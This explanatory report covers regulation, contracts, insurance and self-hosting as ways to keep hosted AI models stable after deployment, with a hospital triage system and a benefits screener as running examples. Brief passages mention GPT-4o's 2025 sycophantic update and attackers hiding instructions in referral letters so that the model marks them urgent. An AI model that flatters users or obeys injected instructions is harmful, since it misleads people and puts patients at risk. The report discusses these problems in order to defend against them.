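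A customer can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. If the hospital fine-tunes the triage model on its own letters, and this amounts to a substantial modification, the Act treats the hospital as the provider of the modified system.

After a system enters use, Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies. This duty applies even if the system isn't updated, so it can also cover input drift. The supplier must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

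Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Many published summaries give the original dates, so an agency should take its date from the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database.

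Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties until someone significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Until then, an agency with an old, unfair screener has a reason not to repair it, because the repair could bring the whole system under the Act.

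### Software versions and type approval for vehicles

Car makers had already faced the problem of changing approved software. In many countries, an authority gives *type approval* to a vehicle model, and the manufacturer can then sell every vehicle of that type. A car that receives new braking software may no longer match the approved type.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. An authority inspects the system and certifies it for at most three years at a time. For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority to extend the approval or get a new one.

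The regulation also ties software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Software relevant to steering, which Regulation 79 covers, has an R79SWIN. When a change to that software requires an extended or new approval, the number must also change. Inspectors can read it through a standard port on the car and check it against the approval. If an update sent over the air fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

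A similar identifier would help the hospital. If each label carried a number linking the model, instructions, documents and serving stack to an approval, an inspector could find every letter that an unapproved version had sorted. The inspector could also see when an alias had moved to a new model three times in four months.

Regulation 156 relies on the software being in the car, where an inspector can read its number, and on the manufacturer usually being able to trace which functions a piece of code affects. Hosted AI often meets neither condition. The model runs on somebody else's servers, and nobody can inspect new weights and conclude that they affect the summaries but not the urgency labels. The hospital would therefore have to treat every change of weights as relevant to the approval.

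### When an update requires a new bias test

A change to the benefits screener may widen the gap between groups even if it doesn't reduce overall accuracy. Few laws specify when someone must test for this again. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Does an update trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The supplier of a high-risk system examines its training and test data for bias | Yes, if the update is a substantial modification; otherwise only general monitoring applies |
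| New York City's Local Law 144, for hiring and promotion | An independent auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | No; the audit must be less than a year old |
| Britain's public sector equality duty | A public body considers how its decisions affect protected groups | The duty is continuous, but sets no particular test or date |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | An organisation using a high-risk system assesses the risk of discrimination | Yes, within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, and at least once a year |

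New York's law is the most specific about measurement. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the calculation does not show whether the people the tool rejected were qualified. An employer could have its tool audited in January, replace the model in February and rely on the old audit until the following January. If it replaced the model in December instead, most of the data for the January audit could come from the old version.

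Colorado's approach fits changing software better, because it requires assessments both on a regular date and after a trigger. But a screener that handles 100,000 applications a year would process about 25,000 in the 90 days allowed for the triggered assessment. Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, amid pressure to rewrite it.

The British duty is vague, but a court has enforced it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. A British benefits agency would therefore be unwise to accept an updated screener on the supplier's assurance alone.

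The agency's own specification is stricter than any of these rules. Before any planned change, the supplier must run last quarter's applications through both the current and new versions. The agency can require this by contract without waiting for legislation.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The case for the triage function might include the claim that it misses at most 1% of urgent letters, with the acceptance test as evidence. After an update, the argument may look just as convincing, but the test was run on a version that is no longer in use.

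Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "living" assurance case that software rebuilds as the system changes. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record of the property, the measure, the value, the test conditions and a hash of the exact file tested. Software can use the hash to detect that a result for the old model doesn't apply to the new one.

Rules then combine these records into larger claims. In Zhao's example, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents counts as "truthful" only if its data are certified as accurate and its search returns more than 90% of the relevant documents in the top five results. An automatic check blocks a release if any required claim lacks support. Zhao has shown this working in a prototype, but not in a hospital or an agency.

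The rules can introduce errors. Zhao suggests that two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 that vote together can be cautiously given the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and the models fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 0.4. A regulator would need to check the rules as carefully as the test results.

A living case removes one weakness of one-time approval. If the supplier replaces the triage model, the old evidence no longer matches the model in use, and the gate stays closed until somebody reruns the tests. A living case helps less when the host changes the model or its servers without telling anyone, because the supplier's software can't hash files it has no access to.

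When a new guideline makes more letters urgent, the function's files stay the same. Every record therefore still matches, even though the miss rate is rising. The hospital could deal with this by giving evidence an expiry date. If the miss-rate record expired after a month, the case would fail unless doctors had reread that month's random sample.

A living case also doesn't cover claims that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a gate built from its existing tests would probably have approved the flattering version of GPT-4o. An automatic gate would also release a model despite testers' unease, unless somebody had written a rule that such unease blocks a release.

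The supplier would normally write the claims, run the tests and control the gate, so a living case provides no independent check by itself. A PCCP could add one. The regulator would authorise the gate's criteria in advance, and the supplier would send the regulator the new records with each release. An inspector could then choose a few releases at random and rerun their tests on letters the supplier had never seen.

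## Contract terms between AI suppliers and their customers

Regulators seldom specify how long a host must keep an old model running or who pays the nurses when a new one fails, so a hospital has to settle these points by contract. It usually signs with an integrator, which buys the model from a host on standard terms it had little say in.

### What hosts promise about a pinned model

Like Anthropic, Microsoft promises that a pinned model's weights will not change. It hosts models from OpenAI and other developers, and says of its generally available ones that "Weights and APIs are fixed". Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, whereas Microsoft states that security patches to the software running a model "don't affect outputs".

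Microsoft's promise is stronger and harder to believe, because even the number of requests a server processes together can change an answer. Perhaps Microsoft means only that its patches don't noticeably affect quality. A hospital that wants to rely on the stronger reading should get it written into its contract.

In 2025, Anthropic promised developers more than it does now, telling them that snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms and do not change". In August of that year, misrouted requests showed that the same snapshot could still give worse service on one platform than on another.

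A promise about weights also does not cover settings or added components. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface no longer accepts a temperature setting, so customers who had fixed the temperature at 0 to get more repeatable answers lost that option. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that combine a model with software tailored to clinical questions. When the model searches the web, it uses a special index of medical sources, so a change to that index could alter the advice even if the weights stayed the same.

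### Notice of retirement

The value of a notice period depends on how long it takes to test a replacement. Suppose the hospital needs five weeks: one to run the regression suite and have doctors read the letters that the two versions label differently, three to run the new version alongside the old one, and one to brief the nurses. If the replacement fails, the supplier must repair it and the hospital must start again. The last column shows how many of these five-week trials fit in the notice period.

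| Host | Time before retirement | Trials that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months' notice | 5 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months' notice | 2 |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | 5 or 1 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | 1 |
| Microsoft, standard global service | Replacement available about 90 days before | 2 |
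| Microsoft, reserved capacity | Replacement available about 30 days before | None |

When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a retirement date 18 months ahead. Customers may not know what will replace the model until Microsoft names the official successor, 90 to 120 days before retirement. Under its lifecycle policy, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before retirement.

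Hosts also reserve the right to give less notice in some cases. OpenAI can do so for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027. These appear to be generally available models, which should have had six months' notice, and OpenAI gave no reason for the difference in its announcement. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

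A supplier's recommended replacement for a retiring model can change while the customer is testing it. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. That summer it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A hospital could finish testing GPT-5.6 Sol and then learn that OpenAI was already recommending a different model.

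Microsoft's automatic upgrades are riskier. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026, it moved customers of its standard regional service to GPT-5.1, which that service had not offered before in any region. A hospital that had to keep its data in one region could not have tried the new model on that service first. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the model then stops working when it is retired. This is the better choice for triage, because every letter goes to a nurse if the model stops, whereas an untested model might mark urgent letters as routine.

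The benefits agency could have even less time to test a new model version. Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. Microsoft gives these customers at least 60 days' notice, but the new version may not be available to test for half of that time.

### What service-level agreements cover

A *service-level agreement* (SLA) sets a measurable standard of service and a remedy if the supplier misses it. SLAs for hosted AI mostly cover whether the server responds. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, downtime means "more than a five percent Error Rate", measured on Google's servers. Wrong answers don't count towards this rate, so a model could label every letter "routine", whatever its contents, without causing downtime.

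The remedy is also small. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, a credit against future bills is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for unavailability, non-performance or other failure, unless the customer's main agreement with AWS provides otherwise. The customer must claim the credit by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, so a hospital that discovers in December that its AI function failed in August would be too late.

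Even a full refund would cover little of the hospital's loss if the function failed. Barking Iguana, a software engineer's blog, gives Amazon's price for extended access to the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each of the hospital's 50,000 letters a year used 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, processing them would cost about $600 a year, or $50 a month. If nurses had to read every letter instead, they would work about 46 extra hours a week, which would cost nearly $1,400 a week at $30 an hour.

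### The clauses a stability guarantee needs

The contract first has to define what counts as a change, because suppliers' own definitions can be narrow. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's reference documentation, on the site Apidog, classifies changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as "backwards-compatible", meaning they should not break a customer's software. A clause requiring notice only of "breaking changes" could therefore fail to cover a new snapshot that responds differently to shorthand. The hospital's definition should name all five parts of the function, along with default settings and safety filters.

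Notice is useful only if the customer can test the new version while the old one is still available. The contract should let the hospital test the new version on the servers that will handle its letters, under the hospital's own privacy rules. The hospital should also keep its test letters, scoring code and results on its own systems. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran such tests, by the end of November.

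The supplier has to keep the old version available after the hospital switches to the new one, or the hospital can't roll back. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for models launched since September 2026, customers may lose access to a model due for retirement if they don't use it for 15 days. A hospital keeping the old version in reserve should therefore send it a few letters every week.

Audit rights matter because hosts may refuse to explain what happened, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they asked about suspected changes. An integrator cannot pass on audit rights it doesn't have, so the hospital should ask to see the relevant terms of the integrator's contract with its host. The hospital also needs prompt reports of faults, including those the supplier has already fixed, because someone has to find and reread the affected letters.

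Some contracts require the supplier to repair a model as well as give notice. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes "retraining windows", which commit a supplier to update or retrain a model within a set time after a serious problem is found. This clause is useful only if the supplier can retrain the model. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027, so an integrator that promised retraining on that platform would have to find another way to do it.

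Exit terms should let the hospital take its logs, instructions and test cases to another supplier. Moving can also let it use a model for longer. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 together with the base model in January 2027, while Microsoft lists October 2027 as the shutdown date for its own customers' fine-tuned versions. But the hospital may have to repeat the fine-tuning at the new host, and the new serving stack would need its own tests.

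### Public purchasing texts

In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers accuracy levels, logs, corrective action, audits and help with explaining individual decisions. It leaves liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract, so adopting the clauses does not settle who pays when the function gets worse.

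In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, also from 2025, told federal agencies to seek terms that let them monitor an AI system's performance throughout a contract, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. It also asked for protection against dependence on a single vendor, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere. These terms come closer to a stability guarantee, but neither text fixes how long the old version must remain available, so an agency has to specify that period itself.

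Australia's model clauses put more weight on human oversight. They offer buyers more than a dozen provisions on it, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper. The newspaper also recommends a procedure for amending contracts when AI law changes.

### Breach or natural characteristic

Customers and suppliers disagree about whether a decline in an AI system's behaviour should count as a breach of contract. A hospital would like any result outside the agreed limits to be a breach, whatever the cause. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), a research company's advice to the heads of technology firms, recommends that contracts describe behavioural drift as "a natural characteristic of AI systems" instead of a breach of warranty. Gartner also suggests making customers check the outputs of critical workflows and setting a separate cap on liability for decisions the AI makes by itself.

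Capellari and Zimmerhansl (2026) reasonably warn in *AI Model Updates Are Now a Board Level Revenue Risk* that technology firms without suitable contracts absorb risks they don't control. An integrator may owe a hospital thousands of dollars for a fault in a hosting company's servers and recover only $50 from that company. If the integrator has to accept that risk for every customer, it will raise its prices or stop selling to hospitals.

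A supplier can bear the cost of drift even if drift is natural, just as car makers give warranties against rust. Gartner's article advises technology firms to define acceptable performance ranges for every AI workflow and monitor the outputs continuously. A supplier that can do this to protect its own revenue can also promise a hospital that its system's miss rate will stay within a set range.

Making customers check everything would also remove most of the benefit, because nurses would be back to reading every letter.

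Morgan Lewis describes a compromise that suppliers may prefer, in which each side is responsible for the processes it controls. For the triage function, it could work like this:

| Cause of the decline | Who can best prevent or limit it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adopts a worse model | Supplier, by testing it | Supplier |
| The host's servers develop a fault | Host | Supplier, which chose the host |
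| A clinic writes in an untested format | Hospital, by sending those letters to nurses | Hospital |
| Doctors adopt a new referral guideline | Hospital, by giving early notice | Hospital, until the supplier has had time to adapt |
| Nobody can identify the cause | Whoever holds the records | Supplier, unless its records show that nothing changed |

The last row matters most in practice because the supplier and host hold nearly all the evidence about the model and servers. If the hospital had to prove the cause, the supplier would benefit from keeping poor records.

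The supplier will still want to cap what it pays. A cap on financial losses is reasonable, but the law may not allow a cap on compensation for injured patients. Under English law, for example, a business can't use a contract term to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

### Insurance for AI performance

Insurance could cover some of the losses that the host's credits do not. Gartner (2026) warns companies' chief lawyers that internal controls and traditional business policies do not adequately address AI risk. It predicts that by 2030 insurers will demand strong risk controls before selling explicit AI liability cover.

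The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 through a product called aiSure. A supplier can guarantee its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re takes on the financial risk if the AI falls short. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays out when a model performs worse than it did at the initial assessment, though an isolated error would not be enough. Both products therefore need a baseline and an agreed measure, as a stability guarantee does.

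The difficult part of insuring an AI function is setting the condition for a payout. Suppose a policy pays if the triage function misses more than 1% of urgent letters in a quarter, and doctors estimate the miss rate by rereading 1,200 random letters marked routine each quarter. Finding just two urgent letters in that sample would put the estimated miss rate above 1%.

| Trigger | Chance of payment at a true miss rate of 0.5% | Chance of payment at a true miss rate of 2% |
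|---|---|---|
| Two missed patients in the sample | 16% | 77% |
| Five missed patients in the sample | Under 0.1% | 15% |

Under the first trigger, the insurer often pays because of chance results when the function is within its limit, and will charge a higher premium to cover this. The second trigger is strict enough to show a breach with 95% confidence, but under it the insurer usually pays nothing even when the function misses twice as many patients as the limit allows. A larger sample would help both sides, and the saving on the premium might pay for some of the doctors' time.

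The hospital should also check the exclusions to see whether the policy covers a retrained model or only the version the insurer assessed, whether a new letter format voids the cover, and whether the policy pays injured patients' claims or only the cost of replacing the service. If the policy covers only the assessed version, it may lapse on the day the host retires that model.

Insurers also have reason to be cautious, because a bad update can simultaneously harm every hospital that uses the same model, whereas fires rarely strike two hospitals at the same time. An insurer can't reduce the risk from a bad update by selling more policies for the same model.

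### For and against freezing a model

A hospital could avoid most disputes about updates by keeping the same model for years. The hospital's test results and any regulatory approval would still apply, and nurses could learn which letters the model handles badly.

A frozen function would lack information about new drugs and revised guidelines, although the integrator could supply some of it through instructions and retrieved documents. Attackers would also keep finding weaknesses. For instance, someone might jump the queue by hiding a sentence in a letter that makes the model mark it urgent. A filter in front of the model may stop this, but the function as a whole would then no longer be frozen.

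Old models also take up chips, and Anthropic says it retires them to make room for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces customers to move to other models and ends researchers' ongoing studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day, but a hospital cannot plan on regaining access.

Hosts sometimes delay or reverse a model's retirement. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time to switch, though it retired the model there in February 2026. In September 2026, Google postponed the retirement of an image model from October to the following March, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Both companies chose to make these changes, and a customer without a contractual right to an extension could only request one.

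Self-hosting an open model gives the hospital more control. NVIDIA's *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?* (2026) calls it the most direct way to control the timing of updates, and points out that pinned versions and contracts still depend on a vendor keeping the model available. NVIDIA sells chips and publishes open models, so it benefits if customers self-host, but the point is correct because nobody can retire weights that the hospital stores on its own disks.

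Most of the hospital's cost would be for idle hardware. If each letter takes five seconds, 140 letters a day keep a server busy for about 12 minutes. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, running a server all year costs about $17,500, compared with $600 for the hosted model. Several hospitals could share a server, but they would also become responsible for the serving stack, including security patches, failed chips and the kinds of software fault that Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find.

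*Long-term support* is a compromise. Publishers of operating systems often maintain selected versions for years, fixing security holes without changing features. A model is harder to maintain this way because correcting one weakness in its weights may change its other behaviour. A host could still promise to keep the weights available for, say, three years, patch the software around them and rerun the customer's tests after each patch.

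Parts of such a service already exist. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access after a shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between customers and model providers. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* policy, models launched before September 2026 stay available for at least 12 months. Barking Iguana describes paid extended access for many of these older models. The hospital's main obstacle would be getting an end date that the host can't bring forward, rather than the price of $600 a year.

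For most hospitals, the best arrangement is probably to freeze the function between planned updates and adopt a new model about once a year. Microsoft's 18 months leave enough time for this. Anthropic generally promises to keep a new model for at least a year, which is also enough but leaves less margin. A hospital that can't tolerate even an annual change, or that must keep working if a host withdraws, has a good reason to run its own model.

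### Patients and applicants outside the contract

Neither the credits nor the insurance payments go to the people the function harms. Suppose an update to the benefits screener raises group B's wrongful referral rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the agency wrongly refers another 750 of the group's 30,000 sound applications. Under the contract, the agency receives and keeps a credit of £20,000, or about £27 for each applicant wrongly referred. Each of these applicants waits six weeks for payments of £100 a week, so together they go without £450,000.

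If the applicant borrowed at high interest, missed the rent or gave up the claim during those six weeks, paying the £600 later does not undo that. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk-scoring model helped select applications for checks. The government later offered each affected parent at least €30,000. By then, some had lost their homes or jobs, and the authorities had taken more than a thousand children from affected families into care.

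Applicants usually can't enforce the supplier's promises either, because they did not sign the contract. English law lets the parties give outsiders that right, but commercial contracts commonly exclude it. Applicants have to rely on other rights, mostly against the agency, such as appealing a refusal or bringing a discrimination claim. Similarly, injured patients can sue a hospital for negligence. A fraud referral that only delays a payment is harder to challenge, because there may be no decision to appeal yet.

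Data protection law may help, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant could argue the same about a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow, but only if the applicant knows that the score exists.

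The agency can make the contract more useful to applicants. It can require the supplier to identify every application that a faulty version handled, and it can commit to reopening those cases without waiting for complaints. It can also keep paying people while it investigates, since a wrongful referral does much less harm if the money still arrives. It can publish the limits and test results so that welfare organisations and lawyers can find patterns that no single applicant could see.

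### A sample set of clauses

These clauses are for the triage function. The clauses and their numbers are invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt them. "Supplier" means the integrator.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Change | A change is any alteration to the model, instructions, documents, tools, serving stack, default settings or safety filters, whoever makes it. |
| 2. Notice | The supplier gives 90 days' notice of a new model and 14 days' notice of any other planned change. |
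| 3. Overlap | The hospital can use both versions throughout the notice period, and the old one for 30 days after the switch. |
| 4. Testing | The hospital may test the new version on the servers that will handle its letters. No planned change takes effect until it meets the specification. |
| 5. Records and audit | Every label carries a version number. The hospital or its auditor may inspect the supplier's change log and rerun any test. |
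| 6. Incidents | The supplier reports a fault that may have altered labels within 24 hours of learning of it, and lists the affected letters within three days. |
| 7. Emergencies | The supplier may make an urgent safety or security change without notice. It must explain the change the same day, and nurses read all letters marked routine until the function passes the regression suite. |
| 8. Rollback | The supplier restores the previous version within four hours of the hospital's request. |
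| 9. Breach | A result outside the specification is a breach unless the supplier shows that an untested letter format or a guideline less than 30 days old caused it. |
| 10. Remedies | After a breach or an emergency change, the supplier pays for nurses to read letters and for doctors to recheck past ones, up to an agreed cap. The cap does not apply to claims for patients' injuries. |
| 11. Exit | The hospital may leave after two breaches in a year, or if no replacement passes before the old model retires. It keeps its logs, instructions and test cases. |

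Suppose the host announces that it will replace the current model with a retrained one in 60 days. The supplier immediately breaches clause 2, because it promised the hospital 90 days' notice. It should have chosen a host with a longer notice period or promised the hospital less notice.

The hospital then tests the replacement on 3,800 urgent letters and finds 20 negative flips and eight positive ones. The miss rate is about 0.32 percentage points higher, which exceeds the 0.3-point margin even before any allowance for chance, so clause 4 blocks the switch. If the supplier has no acceptable model by day 60, nurses have to read every letter. As drafted, clause 10 would not clearly make the supplier pay for this, because a missing model produces no results outside the specification. Clause 9 should therefore also count an interruption of service as a breach.

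Suppose the host moves the model to new chips without telling anyone. The supplier can't give notice of a move it doesn't know about, but the move still counts as a change under the wide definition in clause 1. The hospital's weekly check of borderline letters raises an alarm, so the hospital reruns the regression suite, and the function passes.

No patient has suffered, so there is rightly no breach under clause 9. Clause 2 is less clear, because the host, not the supplier, planned the move. The parties should limit that clause to changes the supplier knew about or could have discovered by asking its host. If the miss rate had risen above the limit, the supplier would have had to pay under clause 10, whether or not it knew about the chips.

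Suppose attackers start hiding instructions in referral letters, and on a Friday night the host adds a filter to stop them. The filter also blocks genuine letters about drug overdoses, which make up 2% of the total. The hospital's software treats the missing label as "nurse to read", so nurses get about 19 more letters a week. Clause 7 allows this emergency safety patch, and nurses also read the roughly 240 letters that the function marks routine over the weekend, to protect patients in case the filter has changed any labels without blocking the letter.

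The patch also raises the share of letters passed to nurses from 5% to 7%, above the specification's limit, which puts the supplier in breach. A two-week exemption from that limit would be fair, as long as the limit on missed patients still applies. Clause 8 would also let the hospital demand the version that attackers already know how to fool. After a security patch, the fallback should be the nurses until the supplier has repaired the filter. The supplier should also have to put the patch through the ordinary tests within 30 days, or it could avoid clause 4 by calling every update an emergency.
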